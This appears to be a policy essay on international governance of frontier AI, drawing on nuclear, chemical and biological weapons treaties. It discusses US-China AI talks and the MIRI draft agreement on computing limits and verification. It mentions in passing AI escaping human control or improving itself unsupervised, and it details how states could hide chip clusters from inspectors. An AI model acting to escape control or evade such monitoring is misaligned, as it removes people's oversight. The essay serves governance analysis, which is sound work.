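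ICAN, the Red Cross and several governments gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to take charge of the subject by shifting the discussion from deterrence to what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Norway held a conference on this in Oslo in March 2013, followed by Mexico in Nayarit in February 2014 and Austria in Vienna that December. Attendance grew from 127 states to 158. Survivors and doctors described burns and radiation sickness, climate scientists forecast crop failures far from any battlefield, and relief agencies said nobody could cope with the aftermath of an explosion in a city. The five oldest nuclear powers boycotted the first two conferences, but the United States and Britain came to Vienna.

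Campaigners for a ban on nuclear weapons argued that every government had a stake because fallout and famine would cross borders. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, credits this argument with opening the way to negotiations. It also recalls that in 2016 Britain's ambassador said the states pressing for a ban had no security concerns, unlike those that opposed one.

In Vienna, Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 states later endorsed the pledge. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to hold negotiations, under rules that let no state block the result. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did nearly all of America's allies. The Netherlands attended because its parliament insisted. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The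 United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. A nuclear-armed state may join first and destroy its arsenal later under an agreed plan, but the members must still designate an authority to negotiate and verify the elimination of that state's nuclear programme (treaty text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Critics called this a serious gap. Supporters of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) could answer that no nuclear-armed state was waiting to be inspected, and that spending years designing inspections would have delayed the prohibition.

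### Nine years later

The treaty entered into force in January 2021. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. By then 75 states had ratified the treaty and another 26 had signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Many governments that voted for the treaty in 2017 have therefore not yet accepted it as binding, although most of them would have to give up very little.

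Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the parties denounced the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence. They also warned against building AI into nuclear command systems and asked the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. Their most practical decision was to set up a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. They put off creating a trust fund to pay for such help and for cleaning up contaminated land.

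Forty-six countries attended as observers. Arms Control Today counted 31 observer states at the previous meeting, in March 2025, although the two counts may treat signatories differently. Interest has fallen among the countries whose support would trouble Washington most. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of parties in 2022, but neither Japan nor any NATO member observed this one, according to Jiji Press's Japanese report.

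Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, argued that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its compensation law for test victims. The timing alone does not show that the conference caused either step, and both concern past tests rather than current arsenals. The president of the General Assembly told delegates that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total is expected to rise, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). In February, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired without a replacement. Inter Press Service reported that members of the older non-proliferation treaty seldom acknowledged the ban at their own review conference this year.

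The evidence on finance is more mixed. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, cited the treaty among its reasons when it decided in January 2018 to sell its holdings in nuclear weapons producers. The Dutch peace group PAX counted 338 financial institutions with substantial ties to the producers in 2021 and 260 in its report of early 2025. But those 260 institutions held shares and bonds worth more than $500 billion, an increase from the previous report. Other investors can buy what a pension fund sells. Some European funds have also loosened their rules on defence companies since Russia invaded Ukraine.

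Financial and political pressure had more effect on cluster munitions than on nuclear weapons. The American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban. It blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for exports. Textron needed foreign customers, whereas the companies that build nuclear missiles sell them to a government that is determined to have them.

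### Norms without the great powers

Adam Bower, a political scientist at the University of St Andrews, makes the case for going ahead without the most powerful states in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). The book examines the Mine Ban Treaty and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Smaller and middle-sized states overrode American objections in negotiating both. Bower argues that such treaties can change what governments expect of one another, including those that refuse to join. Once most countries accept a rule as law, a holdout has to explain why it should be an exception, and it often follows part of the rule to avoid that argument.

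The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and has spent more than any other country on clearing them. It also defended its policy in humanitarian terms, which campaigners had made the normal way to discuss mines. Not all of this was the treaty's doing, since Congress had suspended exports of mines five years before the treaty existed. The restraint has also been unreliable. President Biden limited the use of mines in 2022 and then gave some to Ukraine in 2024. The United States has also turned against the International Criminal Court, and in 2025 it sanctioned several of the judges.

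AI would be much harder to stigmatize than landmines, because hundreds of millions of people use products built on frontier models, while hardly anyone outside an army ever wanted a landmine. Campaigners would probably need to attach the stigma to a specific practice, such as letting AI improve itself without human supervision. They would also need a government that cares about being stigmatized. Britain gave up its cluster munitions partly because it had claimed to share the campaign's concern for civilians. Trump does not claim to share campaigners' concern about AI. He has called the existential threat a "hoax" and said the only safeguard needed is a "high IQ" president, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

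American companies may be easier to embarrass than the American president, because several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. They also need a great deal of outside money for data centres, which in principle makes them more vulnerable to pressure from investors than a missile manufacturer is. The signatories of September's moratorium call have already asked investors to stop funding frontier models. But a pension fund that excluded every company with a stake in frontier AI would have to sell Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which are some of the largest holdings in an ordinary index fund. Few trustees would do that without a law that defined exactly what the companies were doing wrong.

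### How importers got rules on modified crops

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms, especially crop seeds. Governments negotiated it under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States has never ratified.

Talks began in 1996. Most developing countries wanted the right to refuse modified seeds until they had judged the risks for themselves, and environmental groups supported them. The European Union moved towards this position as its shoppers turned against modified food. Six farm exporters, known as the Miami Group, resisted: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay. They feared that importers would use safety as an excuse to protect their own farmers. In Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, the group rejected a text that almost all the other countries were ready to accept.

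The exporters' veto gave them less power than it seemed to, because importers could block their crops without a treaty. A treaty would at least give exporters a common, predictable procedure. Negotiators met again in Montreal and finished the protocol on 29 January 2000.

Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a modified seed for planting and wait for a decision, normally within 270 days. The importing country may refuse even if the science is uncertain. Exporting countries won much lighter rules for crops shipped as food, animal feed or raw material, which make up most of the trade. Those shipments need documents stating that they "may contain" modified organisms, and governments share their approvals through a common database.

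More than 170 parties have joined the protocol since it took effect in 2003, but Uruguay is the only one from the Miami Group. Members must keep their trade with non-members consistent with the protocol's aims, so an American company that wants to sell seed in a member country still needs that country's consent, even though the United States has refused to join.

Buyers also influenced which crops companies sold. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a nearly finished genetically modified wheat after North American farmers warned that customers in Europe and Japan would reject it. Other modified crops did well in the United States, where farmers now plant them on more than 90 per cent of maize and soybean land.

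In 2003 three exporters, the United States, Canada and Argentina, brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization. Three years later a panel ruled that European delays in approving modified crops had broken trade rules. The EU had cited the protocol in its defence, but the panel declined to take it into account because the complaining countries had not joined it.

A similar arrangement for AI would let a country require safety tests before a company could offer a model to its citizens. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and the Future of Life Institute wants every country to shut out unsafe developers. Even one country can make a company change its product this way. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service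 about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check.

Those changes cost little, though, and the comparison with crops doesn't hold for the gravest risks. A country can keep a modified seed out of its fields by refusing it, but barring an AI model gives no protection if the model escapes human control in Texas or attacks computers over the internet. Against such risks, closing a market can only put pressure on the developer, and this works only if losing the sales would hurt the developer more than slowing down.

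### What middle powers could withhold

Middle powers, countries with some international influence but unable to match the United States or China, can bargain with more than access to their customers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies supply most of the specialised memory they need, and Japan is a major source of chipmaking chemicals and equipment. If these four places stopped supplying a developer, it would have serious difficulty building its next generation of data centres.

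The effect would be slow, because chips already installed would keep working. The larger obstacle is that all four rely on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington legal power over their export. So far governments have used this bottleneck mainly on Washington's behalf, as when the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling its best machines to China in 2019. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an alliance of chip-controlling countries deny advanced chips to any country that sets itself up as an unregulated haven for AI. That might work well against a small outsider, but much less well against the United States, which would have to be a member for the alliance to control the supply.

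Middle powers may also want to use their leverage to secure access to advanced AI rather than to press for a treaty. Less than two weeks after Anthropic extended its most advanced model to institutions in 15 partner countries this year, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Washington later lifted the order, but allies had seen how easily they could lose access. The paper advises middle powers to find chokepoints in the supply chain, partly so that the United States will hesitate to cut them off. A government that is bargaining for better access to frontier models will find it awkward to demand that nobody build them.

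Data centres give host countries less influence, since most of the computing power is already in the United States and China. That influence could shrink further. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. It is unclear how far he would carry this out, since his administration has also been promoting exports of American AI technology.

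Any country that used these levers could expect retaliation. The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. In a closer parallel, governments were about to adopt binding charges on ships' greenhouse gas emissions in October 2025 when the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. The EU and much of the industry backed the charges, but the threats swayed enough governments to postpone the decision for a year, by 57 votes to 49.

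A coalition could reduce the risk by making its trade measures take effect only when members represented a large enough share of the world economy, so that no small group had to face Washington alone. Washington could still draw members away one at a time with private offers or threats. Members would also have to believe strongly in the danger, but the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes European and other Western governments turning from new AI rules towards economic growth, with the European Commission proposing to delay parts of its own AI Act. September's Call for Control suggests renewed interest in safety, but its signatories have not threatened to withhold anything.

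Chesterman argues that states still have great power over markets, supplies and companies, but that those who hold power over AI may see little reason to use it for a common purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, the hardest countries to persuade, to restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. Their leadership would give the coalition enough leverage, if both agreed to join.

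### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that it would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He objects to sharing power over AI with other governments, but not to his own government using it. His administration had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models months before the speech, and in September he boasted of "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

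China sounds more willing. In July Xi Jinping called for international cooperation and said no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. At the White House on 24 September he said people could and should keep AI "always under human control", Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation the year before. But it has not publicly offered to limit the training of its own models. Keeping AI under human control does not rule out building it as fast as possible, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that stop others from dominating.

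The two governments have held talks since September, and their results are easy to overstate. Some appear in official documents, while others rest on what one official told reporters. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or "SI", so "SI" in American statements can also mean ordinary AI.

| Subject | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | White House and Chinese foreign ministry statements, September | Written by both governments |
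| A channel for reporting AI incidents to each other | The same statements | Written by both governments |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's prepared speech, 10 November | American expectation |
| Guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control | Chinese account of Xi's remarks to Trump, 19 November | Chinese position |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump to reporters, 20 November | Spoken, with no details |
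| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent on the television channel CNBC, 20 November | Spoken, and in no written statement from the talks |

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI communication channel and hold another exchange by November. Both measures appear in the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, in China's statement. The commitments are real but modest, since neither limits what anyone may build. Trump told reporters that weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and meant to stay ahead. The nuclear Freeze campaign could argue that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal, but a president who believes his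 country is a year ahead will see a freeze as favoring the other side.

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent told an American audience that the US and China expected to compare methods of testing models, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). After the summit, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set joint guardrails, which was new for him. He also repeated his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" while in Shenzhen, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He may therefore accept a deal with China that he would never accept from the UN.

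The military understanding is the most specific of the spoken claims, but Bessent described it in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a general had approved the campaign. Without a written text, nobody can tell which version the two presidents meant.

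Each side also acted against the other while they talked. On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Chinese ministries objected, and a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) said the United States needed to address the friction it had introduced. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese specialist on China, thinks Beijing's aim at these summits is simply to keep talking.

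Even a channel for communicating about AI incidents could be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up their hotline, less than two months before they signed the partial nuclear test ban. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for nearly five years, whereas neither the United States nor China has yet proposed a specific limit on AI to the other.

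### Pressure inside the two countries

Congress can make it illegal for the leading American companies to train a certain kind of model, which a treaty signed only by other countries cannot do. Ordinary courts could enforce such a law without waiting for a treaty. An article in Persuasion proposes that the United States first prohibit superintelligence at home, then work for an international agreement whose members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside it.

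The ban on biological weapons is a precedent for starting in Washington. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and members of Congress began asking what else the army was testing. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country. A treaty banning them opened for signature in April 1972, and the Soviet Union signed at once. Nixon's advisers thought germs were poor weapons for a country that had nuclear ones, so he gave up much less than a president would by halting frontier AI.

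Trump may already be responding to events at home. KJZZ notes that he announced the joint guardrails after a series of technology outages and after midterm voters in both parties showed they opposed unlimited data centre construction. The timing does not prove that either caused the change, and in the same briefing he urged communities to take the companies' money rather than keep data centres out. The pressure will grow when Democrats take over Congress in January.

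Foreign governments can still help American campaigners. Opponents of a federal law usually object that China would race ahead, so a credible Chinese offer, or a treaty text that bound both countries, would remove their best argument. A treaty among other countries might therefore matter more as a draft for the United States and China than for its own legal force.

Campaigners cannot put similar pressure on Beijing. Since 2017, foreign NGOs have needed police registration and a government sponsor to open an office in mainland China, and the law bars them from political activities. Chinese groups also need official registration, the police seldom permit protests, and censors can remove a petition within hours. A Chinese counterpart to ControlAI could not publish a list of legislators who disagreed with the government, and PauseAI could not protest outside DeepSeek's offices.

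In China, influence has to come from people the authorities already trust. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, and Chinese scientists who advise the government have met Western colleagues regularly to discuss the same risks. These scientists can bring evidence to officials in private, but they can't criticise the government openly if it ignores them or breaks a promise. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest programme in history to make them, employing tens of thousands of people. No independent group at home could expose it, and Western governments learned its true size only when senior scientists defected, the first in 1989.

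## Verification and agreements between rivals

The Soviet Union could build biological weapons in secret because the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed, gave no one the right to inspect its facilities. Stigma deters a country from breaking a rule only if others would find out, so it does little to reassure a government that expects its rival to cheat in secret.

Some treaties, such as a ban on landmines, can work despite some cheating, because a country that hides a few thousand mines gains little over neighbours that gave theirs up. But a country that secretly kept nuclear weapons after its rival had destroyed its own could dictate terms. Rivals may still accept a limit if verification would reveal a violation early enough for them to respond. NGOs cannot enter a military site without permission, but scientists outside government have designed and tested inspection systems,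 and have occasionally investigated suspected violations themselves.

### Germs and poison gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Governments accepted this partly because they thought germs had little military use, and partly because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon.

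In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials doubted this but had no right to send anyone to check. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the new government allowed the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to bring a team of independent researchers to the city. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory at the time of the leak. The team published its results in 1994, 15 years after the accident.

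The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which the chemical industry helped make workable, has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors visit these sites. By July 2023 the inspectorate had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

Undeclared weapons are harder to find. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but the inspectorate later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever used this right. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would look foolish and could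 expect a demand to inspect its own territory in return.

### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

In 1945 many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb began campaigning for international control of it. They argued that other countries would soon learn to make one and that there was no defence against it. Within months they founded the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and their 1946 book, *One World or None*, sold more than 100,000 copies. They also helped persuade Congress to put American atomic energy under civilian control.

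In March 1946 a panel advising the US government, led by David Lilienthal and with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific thinker, reported that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to show that none of them was diverting material to bombs. The panel proposed an international authority that would control the mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country that ran such a plant would then be in violation, whatever the plant's stated purpose.

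The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy them within three months. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

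Each side wanted the steps taken in the order that protected its own position. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed the only bombs in the world in return for a promise it could not check. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

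Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan, since in August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The scientists had supplied the most original part of the American proposal, but they had no way to campaign in Moscow.

### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Forty years later, an American NGO did reach Moscow. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration still argued that nobody could verify a full ban, and many Americans assumed that the Soviet Union would never let foreigners monitor tests from its soil.

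In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC physicist, arranged it with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy who also advised Gorbachev. By July American seismologists were taking readings in Kazakhstan, where they eventually had three stations within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet test site. Three more operated in Nevada and California.

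The Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985, so the Kazakh stations at first recorded earthquakes and background noise. When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, officials made the Americans switch their instruments off during each one. That September the partners set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes and recorded those instead. The ground was quiet and the rock carried vibrations well, so nearby stations could detect explosions much smaller than a kiloton.

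The readings were also relevant to an earlier accusation by American officials that the Soviet Union had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, which the two countries had agreed in 1974. Vibrations travel better through the rock under the Kazakh site than under Nevada, so a legal explosion in Kazakhstan could produce the same signal as a larger, illegal one in Nevada. Sceptics replied that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern, or conduct it far from any station.

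In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop all but the smallest American nuclear tests for a year. House leaders dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. In 1988 the two governments measured an explosion at each other's test sites, and the 1974 treaty took effect in 1990 with on-site checks. The United States still went on testing until 1992. The NRDC had disproved the claim that Moscow would never accept monitors on its territory, but the administration also opposed a ban because it wanted to keep testing weapons.

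### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Fear of cheating is just as strong in AI. In September Dario Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China did not honour a slowdown, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal so far, a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its limits on computing power use Nvidia's H100 AI chip as the unit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

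| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² operations and those limits | | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10²² operations | | No approval needed |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

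The main limit is low, at about a third of the computation that DeepSeek used to train V3. The draft counts operations in any number format, which closes the loophole in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 text.

Members would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. A large cluster outside a declared site would be a violation whatever it was used for, a rule that follows the Lilienthal panel's reasoning.

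The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken its limits. At the recent rate of improvement, about threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about a week to perform 10²². The agreement would ban research into more efficient AI chips, ways to spread training across many sites, and better ways of training general-purpose models. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

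Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a state or company anywhere seemed to be building superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. They could then sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first.

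Baruch wanted punishments that nobody could veto. MIRI's proposal would give the United States and China a veto over nearly every decision, including whether to hold a challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, has a 15-member council that could order an inspection by majority vote. The version with vetoes would be easier for the two governments to sign but less useful when one suspects the other. MIRI expects both governments to rely heavily on their own spies and satellites, and its proposal would give them all the data that inspectors collect.

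### What inspectors could find

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them or their components, while existing chips are harder. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use this data in *How to Catch a GPU*, think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

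Inspectors may know who owns a chip but not where it is. Cooling equipment makes large data centres recognisable in satellite images. One automated method for examining these images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones.

How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training above a fixed number of operations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. The times below assume that every chip runs at the speed in MIRI's example.

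| Hidden H100s | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites can usually spot it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

A government could check a limit of 10²⁷ mainly by looking for very large sites. A limit of 10²⁴ would give more protection against dangerous models but be much harder to verify, because the government would have to find clusters that look like ordinary buildings from above. Even at the larger sizes, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state has hidden a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But if inspectors tracked all new chip production, a hidden stock could not grow, and its chips would gradually wear out or become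 obsolete.

Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are doing. They could watch power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. Slow cables between chips would let a company run a finished model but make training a new one difficult. A rival could use its monitoring device to spy, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without any processor that both sides have to trust.

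Other tools could come from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates inspection visits as highly effective but invasive. It rates a newer method, which times how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server, as equally effective and not invasive. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The United States could test this now on the chips it allows companies to export. China may be reluctant to accept the method as neutral, because the United States developed it to keep chips out of China.

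### Research, small clusters and secrets

A ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on large training runs. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, but it could make a lot of progress before then.

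A country could also evade the limit by combining small clusters. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each would hold about 1,000 chips, and none of the sites would exceed the limit. The draft forbids linking them for a single job, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it. Distant chips exchange data slowly, which makes training across sites inefficient today. Better methods could change that, so the draft bans research on them.

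Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, including interviews, automated code reviews, and auditors inside companies, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects. If each person in a secret project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in any year, a project with 2,000 people would almost certainly be exposed within three years, while one with 200 would have a better than even chance of staying secret. But the huge Soviet germ-weapons programme hid its true size for about 15 years, so each person's chance of exposing a project may be far smaller in a closed state.

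AI could make secret projects even easier to hide. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Once they can do all of it, a secret project would still need chips but hardly any people who might reveal it. Inspectors would then have to monitor how existing models are used as well as the training of new ones. In 2025, MIRI thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that verification would become harder the longer governments waited.

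Researchers disagree more about whether governments would accept verification tools than about which tools would help. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds workable ways to verify AI agreements in general, but severe political obstacles to verifying detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but checking such rules for drones would mean examining the software in thousands of them.

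### Objections to the draft

The inspections would be intrusive. A company that wanted to train even a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to inspectors, some of them from a rival country. MIRI admits that secrets could leak. Its draft treaty would require logs of every access, stop inspectors from taking data away, and allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at military sites. MIRI also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. But that agency mostly checks countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas MIRI is asking the two leading AI powers to open their most valuable facilities.

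Enforcement is a harder problem. MIRI cites the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as evidence that states already use force to stop dangerous programmes. It argues that written rules would deter cheats and discourage states from abusing the power to attack. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States, both of which have them, would be much less believable, and carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

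MIRI argues that superintelligence would also kill the people who built it, so a leader who understood this would have no reason to cheat. But leaders who thought the danger exaggerated would still be tempted to cheat, so the draft treaty depends on persuasion as well as inspection. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

Critics also worry about who would hold power under the agreement. Governments would track chips and researchers, and Washington and Beijing could amend the agreement without asking any other member. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. To limit abuse, MIRI proposes keeping inspectors' powers narrow and sharing them among countries. Scher still warns that governments could use some of the proposed checks on research for political repression. The risk would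 be greatest in countries without independent courts, including China, which would run the agreement with the United States.

A deal could also collapse. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A follow-up to *Plan A* reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the computing power that would build up under such a plan "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use it to build more capable AI if the rules broke down. The same objection applies to the MIRI draft, which lets chip production continue. MIRI considered destroying chips or halting production, which could give other countries a decade to respond to a breakout, but decided that monitoring would be enough and would preserve the benefits of existing AI.

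Governments could accept all this in stages. MIRI suggests starting with hotlines, then adding annual confidential reports on data centres and advance notice of large training runs. It also recommends that funders pay for verification trials now. A joint trial at one data centre in each country, with the operators' consent, would be the closest equivalent to the NRDC's seismic stations.

### Persuading a dozen people

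The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which the activist Rufo Guerreschi founded in 2024, is trying to build the political will that is missing in Washington. It has ten member NGOs, including PauseAI's global organisation. Its aims go beyond a ban. According to its project summary, it originally wanted a treaty that would create a safety agency, a public AI laboratory and an agency for secure computing.

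Guerreschi thinks a treaty depends on Trump and Xi. The coalition treats Trump as the obstacle because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance. It focuses on about a dozen people who might influence Trump, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Sam Altman and Pope Leo XIV, and has written a 356-page memo with profiles of them and arguments suited to each. The argument for Trump is that the treaty would be the "deal of the century" and would finish what Truman started on the day Trump was born.

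The coalition spends only about $7,500 a month. It counted more than 85 contacts on an American tour in October 2025, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and held its first round table in Washington in September 2026. It now claims "working channels" to four of the 12 people it considers most important. These are its own figures, and they measure access rather than agreement, whereas ControlAI's signatures at least show that named politicians support a published statement.

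The coalition had hoped that several influential people would privately present the treaty to Trump before a summit with Xi that it expected in April 2026. Trump and Xi have since met at least twice without agreeing to limit AI training. Trump began speaking of "joint guardrails" in November, but no public evidence connects this to the coalition.

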